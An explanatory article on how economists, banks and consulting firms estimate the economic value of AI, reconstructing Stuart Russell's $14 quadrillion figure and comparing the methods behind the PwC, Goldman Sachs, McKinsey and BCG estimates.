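# Estimates of the economic value of general-purpose AI: methods and assumptions

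## What does an estimate of AI's economic value measure?

An estimate of AI's economic value measures how much more an economy would produce, or how much better off people would be, with AI than without it. Most published estimates concern the AI that existed when they were made, or a modest extension of it. A few concern general-purpose AI, also known as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds human ability in every relevant kind of work.

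Four well-known estimates differ very widely. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), the economist Daron Acemoglu put the gain at about 0.66 percent of US total factor productivity over ten years. Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at the bank Goldman Sachs estimated 7 percent of world GDP in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023). The consulting firm PwC expected an extra $15.7 trillion in 2030, according to The Global Treasurer's *PwC sees AI boosting global growth* (2017). In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), the computer scientist gave a US Senate subcommittee a figure of about $14 quadrillion ($14,000 trillion), nearly 900 times PwC's.

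Some of that spread reflects real disagreement about what AI will do, but much of it arises because each of the four estimates measures something different.

### Output and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a given period, usually a year. "Final" means bought by the end user. Callen's *Gross Domestic Product*, written for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), gives the example of flour used to make bread. The bread is the final product, so statisticians do not count the flour a second time. Similarly, a household's chatbot subscription enters GDP directly, but a law firm's subscription is an input and raises GDP only if the firm's own output becomes more valuable. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) suggests that a large share of AI services currently goes to final users, since most firms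 outside the AI industry are still early in adopting them. Estimates of AI's value normally use real GDP, which is adjusted for inflation.

Productivity is the ratio of output to inputs. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, while total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* illustrates the distinction with three trench-digging firms. Alice's ten workers dig a mile a day by hand. Bob's two workers also dig a mile a day, using an excavator that costs as much as eight workers. Bob's labour productivity is five times Alice's, but their TFP is equal because both firms spend the same per mile. Carlos also has two workers and an excavator, but his firm digs a mile and a half a day. His TFP is 50 percent higher because of better management,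 training or something else not counted as labour or capital.

A rise in total factor productivity (TFP) increases GDP by a larger percentage, because it makes new equipment more profitable and firms buy more of it. Walsh reports in *A new look at the economics of AI* that Acemoglu's TFP gain of roughly 0.7 percent becomes a GDP gain of about 1.1 percent on realistic assumptions and 1.8 percent at most. Goldman Sachs's estimate of 7 percent is still much higher, but the gap is narrower than when it is compared with Acemoglu's TFP figure. Acemoglu's estimate is also for the United States, while Goldman Sachs's is for the world.

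### Flows, totals and present values

PwC's estimate of $15.7 trillion is the difference between world output in 2030 with AI and without it. That is a 14 percent increase in GDP, which implies a world economy of about $112 trillion without AI. The estimate is an amount for one year, though a reader could easily mistake it for the sum of all gains between 2017 and 2030. Goldman Sachs's estimate of 7 percent, or almost $7 trillion, is also an amount per year.

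Russell's figure is a present value: the sum today that is equal in worth to a whole stream of future amounts. To compute one, an economist marks down each future amount by a yearly percentage, the discount rate. If the stream pays A₁ after one year, A₂ after two and so on, and the discount rate is r, then

PV = A₁/(1 + r) + A₂/(1 + r)² + A₃/(1 + r)³ + …

For a constant amount A that continues forever (a perpetuity), the endless sum shrinks to a short formula:

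PV = A / r

At a discount rate of 5 percent, $100 a year forever is worth $100 / 0.05 = $2,000, because $2,000 in an account that pays 5 percent interest would yield $100 a year forever. About half of that value comes from the first 14 years. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the same $100 a year is worth $5,000.

An estimate of the same gain can vary widely depending on whether it is stated as a yearly flow, a ten-year total or a present value. Suppose a technology immediately and permanently adds 1 percent to a $100 trillion world economy that otherwise stays the same size. The gain is $1 trillion a year, or $10 trillion over ten years. Its present value at a 5 percent discount rate is $1 trillion / 0.05, or $20 trillion.

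If the gain instead builds up evenly over ten years, growth is about 0.1 percentage points a year faster during that decade and then returns to its old rate. The ten-year total falls to $5.5 trillion and the present value to about $16 trillion. The 0.1-point rise in growth and the $16 trillion present value both correctly describe the same technology under the same assumptions, although the first sounds like a sceptic's estimate and the second like an enthusiast's.

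The invented technology changes the level of output. After the ten-year build-up, the economy stays 1 percent larger than it would have been. A technology that permanently raised growth by 0.1 percentage points would have the same effect over the first decade, but the gap would reach roughly 5 percent after fifty years and 10 percent after a hundred, and would keep widening. Headlines often omit how long a growth rate lasts, so readers can't tell which case applies. Hatzius and colleagues, for example, estimate that US labour productivity would grow just under 1.5 percentage points a year faster over a ten-year period. They add that the yearly boost would be roughly half as large if the same gains took twenty years to arrive.

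### Baselines, forecasts and potentials

Each of these estimates is the difference between an economy with AI and a baseline, the path the estimator assumes the economy would follow without it. Nobody can observe both. PwC built its baseline from population growth, growth in the capital stock, and technological change at its historical average rate. The last of these is a problem, as PwC concedes, because historical growth already includes the effects of earlier major technologies. AI might add to the historical average, or it might keep growth at that average as the effects of older technologies fade. If the second is closer to the truth, PwC has counted part of its $15.7 trillion twice, because that part is already in the baseline.

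The word "baseline" can mislead because it does not always mean the path without AI. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* uses "baseline scenario" for the bank's central case for AI, which assumes widespread adoption over ten years and gives an extra 1.5 points a year.

Most of these numbers also describe AI's potential effect rather than forecast growth. PwC tells readers to treat its result as the potential "size of the economic prize", not as an estimate of future growth, because trade policy, financial crises and many other factors will also affect GDP. Hatzius and colleagues describe what generative AI could do if it delivers on its promise. They considered its capability and timing so uncertain that they kept the result out of Goldman Sachs' own economic forecasts, and their scenarios for the yearly US productivity boost range from 0.3 to about 3 percentage points.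 People tend to drop the condition when they repeat such figures, although the title of the bank's public summary, *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent*, keeps the "could".

Acemoglu's estimate is the closest to a forecast, because he asks how much of the work AI could do will be profitable for it to do within ten years. He estimates about 5 percent of all tasks in the economy. Russell's estimate is the furthest from a forecast. It assumes that general-purpose AI is successfully built and that people use it to raise everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living.

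The largest and smallest estimates probably differ more because they assume different technology than because of any difference in accounting. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, compared published scenarios for world GDP per person and reached the same view. They say that AI researchers who publish high estimates expect AGI, while most economists do not, and that the low estimates consider only the capabilities of recent models. A low estimate for chatbots and a high one for AGI can therefore both be right.

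### How easily one input replaces another

The models behind the estimates also rely heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when the relative price of those inputs changes by 1 percent.

A hypothetical office produces reports from two equally important inputs, drafting and checking. With ten hours of each, it finishes ten reports a day. Then AI raises the supply of drafting to the equivalent of 100 hours, while checking stays at ten. If the elasticity of substitution between them is zero, every report needs a fixed amount of both, and the office still finishes ten. With an elasticity of 0.5, it finishes about 18, and no amount of drafting can raise output above 20. With an elasticity of one, it finishes about 32, and more drafting can raise output without limit.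 If the two are perfect substitutes, surplus drafting can replace checking, and the office finishes 55.

Drafting increases tenfold in each case. When the elasticity is below one, the scarce input, checking, limits total output. An AI that could also do the checking would raise that limit, which is why estimates for AI that does every kind of work are so much larger than estimates for AI that does only some of it. Russell himself notes that AI cannot create more land or raw materials, so some inputs would still be scarce.

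### What GDP leaves out

Three of the four headline figures are expressed in terms of GDP or build on it, and the fourth measures productivity in producing it. GDP measures output, and economists have long warned against reading it as a measure of welfare.

Unpaid work in the home is the standard example of production that GDP leaves out. In Callen's example, a baker adds to GDP when he bakes a loaf for a customer but not when he bakes the same loaf for his family. Statisticians call the line between what GDP counts and what it leaves out the production boundary, and the IMF (2017) observed that where to draw it is a matter of judgment. Some of AI's benefits fall outside it. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026), which studied the internet browsing of US households, concludes that ChatGPT makes productive online tasks more efficient and so frees time for leisure. An hour saved on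 household paperwork and spent in the garden does not change GDP.

Similarly, if AI helps a doctor catch a disease early, the patient gains years of life, but spending on treatment may well fall, and GDP with it.

Output can also rise without much gain in welfare. Kroese (2024) points out in *GDP in the Future* that $100 of concert tickets and $100 of courtroom litigation add the same amount to GDP. Spending on repairs after an accident counts too. According to Walsh, Acemoglu thinks AI could raise GDP while overall welfare declines, for instance through more manipulative algorithms or more sophisticated security threats.

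Free and very cheap AI services are the hardest to value because GDP measures value by price. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that AGI could widen the gap between price and value, since digital goods that become plentiful may end up costing almost nothing, however much they benefit people. Economists usually measure this gap as consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what they actually pay. Someone who would pay $30 a month for a chatbot but gets it free has a surplus of $30 a month, none of which appears in GDP.

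*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates this surplus for the United States. In March 2026, the researchers asked about 2,000 adult users whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT for one month in exchange for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They used the share who refused each amount to estimate a demand curve. By this estimate, the average user would need $124.50 to go without the tools for a month. Multiplied by 115 million users and twelve months, that comes to $172 billion a year. By comparison, the main vendors' worldwide consumer revenue was an estimated $14.2 billion in 2025.

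The result is good evidence that revenue badly understates what users get, but the exact total is much less certain. The median user would have given up the tools for about $11, so a minority with very high valuations raises the average. Some 12 percent would not give them up even for $500, and those people account for at least $60 of the $124.50, or roughly half. Brynjolfsson and colleagues capped valuations at $500, which biases the total downward. On the other hand, people answering a survey may name prices that they would not stick to if real money were involved. Nearly half of the respondents also used the tools for work, and some of the value they report may already show up in GDP as higher output, so adding the $172 billion to a GDP estimate could count some of it twice.

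Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, on the project's tracking page, reports a later survey round that put the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. The number of users had grown since March, but the value per user had fallen slightly.

The table sets the consumer surplus estimate beside the four headline figures.

| Source | Date | Quantity measured | Horizon | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
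| Acemoglu | 2025 | US total factor productivity: 0.66 percent higher in total | Ten years | US productivity without the new AI |
| Hatzius and colleagues | 2023 | Yearly world GDP: 7 percent higher, almost $7 trillion | Ten years, starting once about half of businesses use generative AI | World output without generative AI |
| PwC | 2017 | Yearly world GDP: 14 percent higher, $15.7 trillion | The single year 2030 | Steady growth, with technological change at its historical average |
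| Russell | 2023 | Present value of a tenfold rise in world GDP: about $14 quadrillion | Open-ended | World GDP at its present level |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 2026 | US consumer surplus from AI chatbots: $172 billion a year | One month in 2026, multiplied by twelve | The same users with no AI chatbots |

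## Where does the figure of 14 quadrillion dollars come from?

The figure comes from *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019), a book about the dangers of AI and how to keep control of machines more capable than their makers. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked what human-level AI would be worth if people used it for one "prosaic" goal, giving everyone on Earth a living standard that people in a developed country would consider respectable. His calculation takes up a couple of paragraphs and two endnotes.

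### The calculation

Russell set "respectable", "somewhat arbitrarily", at the 88th percentile of income in the United States, meaning an income higher than 88 percent of Americans have. According to US Census Bureau survey data, that was $100,000 a year in 2016. World GDP per person in the same year was $10,133, according to the United Nations. The first number is 9.87 times the second, hence the "almost tenfold" increase.

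The rest is arithmetic:

World GDP with AI: $76 trillion × 9.87 = $750 trillion a year

Gain: $750 trillion − $76 trillion = $674 trillion a year

Present value: $674 trillion / 0.05 = $13,480 trillion, or about $13.5 quadrillion

Russell gives both GDP figures, the gain in GDP, the 5 percent discount rate and a result of "roughly $13,500 trillion". He does not show the multiplication by 9.87 or the division by 0.05, so those two steps are reconstructions, but they reproduce his numbers almost exactly. Dividing by 0.05 is the perpetuity formula, which assumes that the full annual gain starts immediately and stays constant forever.

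Russell calls the 5 percent a "discount factor", a term economists usually use for the multiplier that marks down each successive year, which would be about 0.95 here. The total is the same either way, because counting the first year in full and each later year at 0.95 of the one before also gives 20 times the yearly gain. The choice of 5 percent matters much more, since a rate of 2 percent would make the total two and a half times as large.

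He called the result a "ballpark figure" in "very crude terms" and added that such numbers are made up unless someone can explain how AI would raise living standards that far.

### Earlier and later versions

One of Russell's endnotes describes an earlier estimate by the mathematician I. J. Good, who valued human-level AI at no less than one "megaKeynes", or a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes. A 1963 estimate valued Keynes's contributions at £100 billion, so a megaKeynes comes to around $2,200 quadrillion in 2016 dollars, some 160 times Russell's figure. Good based his valuation mainly on AI's potential to ensure that humanity survives indefinitely, though he later wondered whether the value should have been negative.

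Russell's own figure has changed little since 2019, but his 2023 testimony leaves out most of the explanation. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, repeats the derivation with the same inputs and gives $13.5 quadrillion. His written Senate testimony of July 2023, which his research centre republished as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), rounds this to "about 14 quadrillion dollars" and mentions neither the percentile nor the discount rate. In his spoken opening statement, *AI Regulation*, Russell changed "about" to "at least", which turns a rough central figure, already rounded up, into a minimum.

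Shortform's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025) and StationLM's *The Diary Of A CEO with Steven Bartlett* (2025), both summaries of a December 2025 podcast interview, give $15 quadrillion. Neither explains the increase. Dividing the whole $750 trillion, instead of only the gain, by 0.05 gives exactly $15 quadrillion, but Russell may have rounded up again or used newer data.

Newer data would support the Senate figure. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) puts world output at roughly $100 trillion a year. If output rose to $100,000 a year for each of 8 billion people, the total would be $800 trillion. That is a gain of $700 trillion a year, with a present value of $14 quadrillion.

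The most prominent reuse of the figure is in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from AGI. The paper cites Russell's 2022 essay in a section on AGI's benefits, keeps his assumptions of the 88th percentile and 5 percent, and arrives at the same 13,500 trillion dollars. It calls the scenario plausible but does not test it.

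The figure fits the paper by Shah and colleagues less well than it fits Russell's. Shah and colleagues consider, as an illustration, AI that matches the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Russell's tenfold gain also requires robots that can build bridges, perform surgery and cook dinner. Some of the $13.5 quadrillion would therefore come from machines other than those Shah and colleagues mainly discuss.

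The same section quotes an estimate that teaching every child basic skills would add $732 trillion to world GDP over the rest of this century. By comparison, Russell's scenario adds nearly that much every year.

### Is tenfold the right multiple?

The multiple of ten is probably too high for the goal that Russell describes. An average of $100,000 per person would make the world richer per person than the United States, where GDP per person was about $58,000 in 2016. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) puts the current US figure at around $86,000.

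Part of the problem is that Russell compares an income with GDP per person. The $100,000 is an income that some people or households receive (his endnote does not specify which). GDP per person is everything an economy produces, including new factories and government services, divided by the whole population, including children. In the world Russell describes, a family of four would account for $400,000 of output a year, which few Americans would consider the minimum for a "respectable" standard of living.

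He also compares incomes at market exchange rates, which understate living standards in poorer countries because rents, haircuts and most other local services cost less there. Purchasing-power parity (PPP) corrects for this by valuing the same goods at the same prices everywhere, so it is the better measure for a claim about living standards.

In rounded World Bank figures for 2023, GDP per person at market rates was about $13,000 for the world, $41,000 for the European Union and $83,000 for the United States. At PPP, the world average rises to about $23,000 and the EU's to about $60,000, while the US figure stays the same. The table shows the results of Russell's calculation for 8 billion people with those averages as targets.

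| Target for average world output per person | Multiple needed | Yearly gain | Present value at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's $100,000 (2016, market rates) | 9.9 | $674 trillion | $13,500 trillion |
| US average, market rates | 6.4 | $560 trillion | $11,200 trillion |
| EU average, market rates | 3.2 | $224 trillion | $4,500 trillion |
| US average, PPP | 3.6 | $480 trillion | $9,600 trillion |
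| EU average, PPP | 2.6 | $296 trillion | $5,900 trillion |

None of the four alternatives requires a tenfold rise, and lifting the world to the EU's average living standard takes a factor of only 2.6. The present values fall by less than the multiples suggest because world output is much larger at PPP than at market rates, so a smaller multiple applies to a larger base. (PPP amounts are in "international dollars", so they are not directly comparable with a company's budget.) Every row is within a factor of about three of Russell's total. His generous definition of "respectable" inflates the sum but doesn't account for most of its size.

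### What the sum leaves out

The calculation does not subtract the cost of the machines. GDP is a gross measure, so it includes the output needed to replace equipment as it wears out. An economy run largely by AI and robots would need a great many chips, power plants and robots. If a quarter of the extra output went into building and replacing them, the rest would be worth about $10,100 trillion.

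The figure also leaves out the chance of failure, because Russell values only the case in which AI succeeds. A 50% chance of success would halve the expected value, assuming failure causes no losses. In the testimony that gives the $14 quadrillion figure, Russell also warns that AGI could lead to human extinction.

The gain would also take time to arrive. Russell allows for this in an endnote, where the value drops to $9,400 trillion if the growth takes ten years and $6,800 trillion if it takes twenty. Those figures appear in the main text of the 2022 essay, but not in the Senate testimony.

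Russell compares a world economy of $750 trillion with one that stays at $76 trillion forever, although output had already reached roughly $100 trillion by 2023 (some of that rise was inflation). If the economy would have grown by 3 percent a year without AI, it would have reached $750 trillion by itself in a little under 80 years, and AI would add nothing after that. The present value falls only to about $11,600 trillion, because a 5 percent discount rate gives very little weight to distant years. If AI instead kept the economy at ten times a baseline growing by 3 percent a year, the present value would be about $33,700 trillion. Russell doesn't specify whether AI raises output to a fixed level or multiplies it by ten, since the two are the same when the baseline is flat.

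Land and raw materials would still be limited, and Russell notes that not everyone can have a mansion in a private park. In the 2022 essay he expects land, human attention and perhaps raw materials to become relatively more expensive. The $100,000 might therefore not buy the life it is supposed to buy. An American at the 88th percentile lives in a good neighbourhood partly because most other people can't outbid them for the house. If everyone had the same income, the price of the house would rise. Russell also expects political obstacles, since companies, elites or whole countries may try to hoard the technology.

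### How wrong could it be?

The calculation still has considerable merit as an order-of-magnitude argument. It needs no new science, since hundreds of millions of people already live at roughly the EU or US standard with existing technology. What poorer countries lack is mainly skill, organisation and equipment. General-purpose AI would by definition supply the first two and could help build the third.

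Russell illustrates this with automated taxis. If ten people can manage a fleet of a thousand vehicles, each person provides a hundred times as much transport as a driver does. The same could apply to making the cars and mining the ore, and some iron mines in northern Australia were already almost completely automated when he wrote. World GDP per person also rose tenfold between 1820 and 2010, but that took a long series of inventions, from railways to the internet, whereas Russell's scenario only puts existing inventions to wider use. The figure is not an upper limit, because it excludes any value from curing diseases, personal tutoring for every child or faster science.

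The headline figure could easily be ten times too high, because several fairly mild corrections compound. Using the US average at PPP as the target gives $9,600 trillion. A twenty-year phase-in removes about half of that, according to Russell's own endnote. Setting aside a quarter of the remainder for machines leaves $3,600 trillion, and allowing for an even chance of success leaves $1,800 trillion. With the EU average as the target, the same corrections leave about $1,100 trillion.

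A tenth of Russell's figure is $1,350 trillion, which corresponds to a gain of about $67 trillion a year. That gain would nearly double the world output of 2016. It is also more than four times PwC's estimate for 2030 and almost ten times Goldman Sachs's yearly figure, so general-purpose AI would still be worth far more than the AI in those forecasts.

Russell's comparison with investment also still holds. In 2019 he compared the prize with the tens of billions of dollars a year then spent on AI research and development. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reports that analysts expected US capital spending on AI alone to exceed $600 billion in 2026. At that rate, a gain of $67 trillion a year would still be about 110 times as large as the spending. However, the gain is to the whole world, while the spending is by a few companies, which would collect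 only what they could charge for.

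## How do consulting firms and banks arrive at trillions?

Consulting firms and banks start from today's economy and estimate how much AI would add to it, usually one industry or kind of task at a time. They consider AI that already exists or seems close, not the general-purpose AI that Russell valued. Most have published at least an outline of their method, so readers can see which assumptions produce the trillions.

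### PwC's model of the world economy

PwC's *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018), the technical report behind the estimate of $15.7 trillion for 2030, divides the gain into $6.6 trillion from higher productivity and $9.1 trillion from consumer demand for better products. PwC estimated the two effects separately and fed both into a computable general-equilibrium model, a large set of equations that describes who buys what from whom across an economy.

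A computable general equilibrium model begins with a table of purchases in a past year: how much steel the car industry bought, how much households spent on transport, how much each industry paid in wages. PwC took its tables from the Global Trade Analysis Project, a database at Purdue University, and merged 140 countries and 57 industries into seven regions and seven sectors. The modeller then adds rules for how firms and households respond to prices, including elasticities of substitution. A computer searches for a set of prices at which supply equals demand in every market. To find the effect of AI, the modeller solves the equations with and without it and compares the results.

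Suppose AI lets a car maker build the same number of cars with fewer workers. Cars become cheaper, people buy more of them, and the car maker orders more steel. The workers who lost their jobs look for others, which holds down wages elsewhere and lets other industries expand. The model adds up all of these effects. Since every purchase is also somebody's income, it can't count the same dollar twice, which is an advantage over totalling the savings of individual companies. However, the modeller has to supply the size of the initial change, and the model provides no check on that figure. PwC notes that researchers have tested very few models of this type against history, although the Purdue project's own model is one of those tested.

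To estimate the productivity gains, PwC needed to know how much output rises when firms use more AI. No statistics on AI use existed, so it used the stock of software, databases, computer hardware and machinery as a proxy and measured how labour productivity had changed with that stock between 1997 and 2015. A 1 percent increase in the stock per worker was associated with 0.51 percent higher productivity in North America and 0.94 percent in China. PwC multiplied these ratios by a forecast of how much AI firms would install by 2030. That forecast depended on an earlier PwC study of how many jobs machines could take over.

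Ordinary computers and factory machines may be a poor guide to AI. PwC also used its estimates even where they were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and it raised negative ones to zero, which can only increase the total. It had no automation estimates for China, so it used South Korea's, although China's gain of $7.0 trillion is the largest of any region.

The demand part is weaker still. PwC and Fraunhofer, a European research organisation, collected about 300 possible uses of AI and scored each from 1 to 5 on how far it would personalise a product, improve its quality or save the customer time. To convert the personalisation scores into economic quantities, PwC relied on a Deloitte consumer study, from which it calculated that people would pay 25 percent extra, on average, for a personalised product. For quality, it found no suitable research, so it asked members of its own UK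 economics team for the smallest effect each score could reasonably imply.

Someone who would pay 25 percent more for a personalised jacket cannot pay 25 percent more for everything, because their income hasn't changed. PwC recognises this, and most of the gain in its model comes later, when better products raise profits, profits attract new firms, and competition lowers prices so that households can afford more. This only works if new firms can enter AI markets as easily as they enter markets today, and PwC warns that a few companies with exclusive control of data might keep competitors out.

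PwC ran three sensitivity tests. If adoption takes ten years longer, the gain in 2030 falls to $11.2 trillion. If adoption starts late and then speeds up, the gain is $14.2 trillion. Cutting the assumed effect on product quality by 35 percent lowers the gain by only half a trillion, to $15.2 trillion. This small drop suggests that quality contributes little. If the relationship is roughly proportional, quality is worth about $1.4 trillion of the $9.1 trillion. PwC found that saved time adds almost nothing, so personalisation would have to supply most of the rest, and the estimate depends heavily on the Deloitte study.

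All three tests include the demand part. Without it, the gain in 2030 would be $6.6 trillion, or 5.8 percent of world GDP.

### PwC's scenarios for 2035

In 2025 PwC published three new scenarios for how much AI could add to world GDP by 2035. The gain is 15 percentage points in the most favourable scenario, in which governments and companies cooperate and the public trusts AI. It is 8 points in the middle scenario and 1 in the worst. The highest figure is close to PwC's older estimate of 14 percent, which was for an earlier date, but PwC used a different method to reach it.

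PwC's *Value in motion*, the methodology document for the scenarios, describes a simulation of how a single company makes decisions about AI. Budgets, incidents, public trust and regulation influence one another, and PwC's staff graded the strength of each link from extra small to extra large. Each size has twice the effect of the one below, so an extra-large link is 16 times as strong as an extra-small one. PwC then simulated a mix of responsible, typical and reckless companies, which do not compete with each other. In the best scenario, about two-thirds of the companies are fully responsible, while in the worst, about two-thirds do no more than the law requires. PwC chose these shares through discussions with its specialists.

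The new method addresses the possible double counting in the 2017 baseline. PwC cut baseline growth by 20 percent so that it could add AI's contribution separately. It took that percentage from a 2011 paper by two McKinsey researchers about the internet's contribution to growth, and it admits that the true share is unknown.

The correction makes the headline figure harder to interpret. If the world economy would otherwise have grown by 3 percent a year from 2023 to 2035, cutting that to 2.4 percent leaves it about 7 percent smaller in 2035. Roughly half of a 15 percent gain would then only restore the growth that PwC had removed. A reader who adds the full 15 percent to an ordinary economic forecast would therefore expect about twice as much extra output as the scenario contains.

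PwC also lowered its baseline to account for climate damage, using a paper that *Nature* has since retracted. PwC says a revision would not change the relative size of the three scenarios.

### Goldman Sachs's count of exposed work

Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs started with O*NET, a US government database that lists the work activities in about 900 occupations and rates the difficulty of each activity. They judged that generative AI could perform 13 of 39 types of activity, up to the fourth level on a seven-point scale of difficulty. From this they estimated that about two-thirds of US jobs include some tasks exposed to automation by AI, and that AI could do about a quarter of all US work. They put the share of work AI could do worldwide at 18 percent, because more people in poorer countries do manual jobs.

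Goldman Sachs then converted exposure to AI into output. It assumed that AI would replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half of the work, which make up about 7 percent of US employment. Another 63 percent of workers would keep their jobs and get more done. Goldman Sachs based the size of this productivity gain on studies of companies that had already adopted AI. It also assumed that most displaced workers would find new jobs that were only slightly less productive than their old ones.

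A large part of the estimated gain depends on the assumption that displaced workers find new jobs. AI would already be producing what they used to produce, so whatever they make in their new jobs would be extra output.

Goldman Sachs's world figure also combines a large gain in the United States with a much smaller one elsewhere. An extra 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years would leave US labour productivity about 15 percent higher. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output, so if working hours didn't change, it would supply nearly 4 percentage points of the 7 percent world gain. The rest of the world would gain only about 4 percent on average.

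### McKinsey's uses, activities and costs

*The economic potential of generative AI* (Chui, Hazan and colleagues, 2023), a report from the consulting firm McKinsey, combines two estimates. The first values 63 business uses, such as answering customers or writing code, at $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. The second values the working time that generative AI could save on the activities in each occupation. The estimates overlap because both include, for example, the gain from faster customer-service agents. After subtracting the overlap, the combined total is $6.1 trillion to $7.9 trillion a year.

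They also expressed the effect as adding 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth until 2040, depending on how fast firms adopt the technology and what workers do with the time they save. The dollar estimates became much better known, and are often quoted without the range. For example, The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* reports that McKinsey thought AI could add $4.4 trillion, the top of its range for business uses alone, to the world economy.

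McKinsey's estimates of what AI can do have since become very large. In *Agents, robots, and us* (2025), McKinsey calculated that existing technology could, in theory, automate activities that take up 57 percent of US working hours. But automating an hour of work is not worthwhile if the AI costs more than the worker. In *The AI value curve*, published in October 2026, McKinsey tried to count only the work where AI is cheaper.

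According to ZDNet Korea's *AI에 일 맡기면…CEO는 시간당 20달러 아끼고 웨이터는 손해* (2026), which gives a detailed account of the method, the calculation has two steps:

Gain per hour = labour cost − cost of using AI − cost of human review and rework

Annual value = gain per hour × hours of work that AI could do

McKinsey estimated the gain from AI for 831 occupations in different industries and regions, then added up the cases where the gain was positive (EconoTimes, *McKinsey Models $850 Billion Cut to AI Work Value Under Higher Costs*, 2026). The total was $2.52 trillion a year. Finance and insurance had the largest share, at $530 billion, followed by education at $410 billion.

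AI costs about the same everywhere but wages vary, so the gains are largest where labour is expensive. On the world average, using AI for an hour of a chief executive's work yields a gain of about $20, compared with about $6 for a software developer and a loss of about $2 for a waiter. In the United States, the developer's figure is more than $30. For chief executives, McKinsey has in mind using AI to prepare meetings and summarise documents, not to replace the executives.

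Review costs depend on how quickly a person can check the result. ZDNet Korea gives a rule of thumb that McKinsey borrowed from David Tepper, chief executive of Ascerta: an AI agent is worth using if its chance of success is higher than the checking time divided by the time the job takes by hand. If a job takes an hour by hand and checking takes ten minutes, a success rate of 17 percent is enough. The rule leaves out the price of the AI.

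When McKinsey assumed that AI cost 30 percent more, the total fell by 34 percent, to $1.67 trillion, and the US part fell from $960 billion to $640 billion, according to IANS's *AI could create $2.5 trillion in annual value globally* (2026). The total is this sensitive because the gain is the difference between two much larger amounts. If a worker costs $30 an hour and AI with review costs $20, the gain is $10. If the AI cost rises by 30 percent, to $26, the gain drops to $4. For a worker who costs $24, the same increase turns a gain of $4 into a loss of $2, and the task is no longer counted in the total.

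In the test, a 30 percent increase in costs removed $850 billion from the total, so the original costs must have been at least $2.8 trillion a year. Employers would therefore have to replace at least $5.3 trillion of labour costs to gain $2.52 trillion. By the same arithmetic, AI that was 30 percent cheaper would raise the total to at least $3.4 trillion.

Costs could rise or fall. The price per unit of AI output has dropped sharply, but many companies' use has grown faster, and McKinsey cites an estimate that business spending on language models tripled in the year to the end of 2025. The $2.52 trillion figure also excludes one-off spending on computing, training and reorganisation, and doesn't account for legal limits on replacing workers. McKinsey assumed that AI could do the same share of an occupation's work in every country.

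The 2026 figure is less than half of the 2023 one, but it covers only existing work and subtracts the running costs, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean McKinsey has become more pessimistic.

### BCG's estimate for one country

The consulting firm BCG shows more of its working than the others. BCG's *AI Productivity Model Methodology Note* estimates the gain to the United Kingdom between 2026 and 2036 by multiplying three numbers for each of 19 sectors:

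Gain in total factor productivity = productivity gain per AI user × share of work exposed to AI × increase in the share of firms using AI

Take an invented sector in which AI makes its users 15 percent more productive and affects 30 percent of the work. BCG assumes that the share of firms using AI rises by 68 percentage points, so the sector's gain is 0.15 × 0.30 × 0.68, or about 3.1 percent. BCG weights each sector by its size, adds them up and multiplies by 1.75 to convert the result into labour productivity. An economy made up entirely of such sectors would gain about 5.4 percent over the decade. (Academic economists use much the same formula, with inputs of their own.)

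In BCG's three scenarios, AI raises UK labour productivity growth by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points a year. The scenarios differ mainly in how many sectors go beyond general-purpose chatbots and build AI into their own systems. The gain totals £400 billion to £1 trillion over ten years. UK output is roughly £3 trillion a year, so the higher figure is about 3 percent of what the country would produce in that time.

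The results depend heavily on the assumed rate of adoption. BCG assumes that AI will spread through British firms as the internet did, from 8 percent of firms in 2026 to 76 percent in 2036. The 8 percent counts only firms that process data with machine learning. In the same official survey, about 35 percent of firms reported using AI of some kind. Starting from 35 percent would reduce the increase to 41 points and cut every result by about 40 percent. BCG chose the narrow definition because it thinks only that kind of use brings the gains in its formula. This choice is reasonable, but it makes 76 percent hard to reach, since many firms went online without changing much about how they worked.

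Some of BCG's other choices raise its estimate, and others lower it. Where a single study gave a range of productivity gains, BCG used the upper limit, and it assumed that workers put all the time they save to productive use. But its default gain of 15 percent is half of what some other studies assume, and it considers only current AI. BCG says its estimate "is not a GDP forecast."

### What the estimates have in common

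Each of these estimates requires a judgement about which work AI can do and an assumption about how widely it will be used. The table shows where both come from in five of the estimates.

| Estimate | What AI can do | How far it spreads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, 2017 | Scores for about 300 uses; past effects of computers and machinery | S-shaped curve, slower in regions that score lower on innovation | $15.7 trillion in 2030 |
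| PwC, 2025 | Specialists' judgement, graded by size | Simulated companies, with an assumed mix of responsible and reckless ones | Up to 15 percentage points of world GDP by 2035 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Economists' choice of activities and difficulty level | Widespread use over ten years | 7 percent of world GDP |
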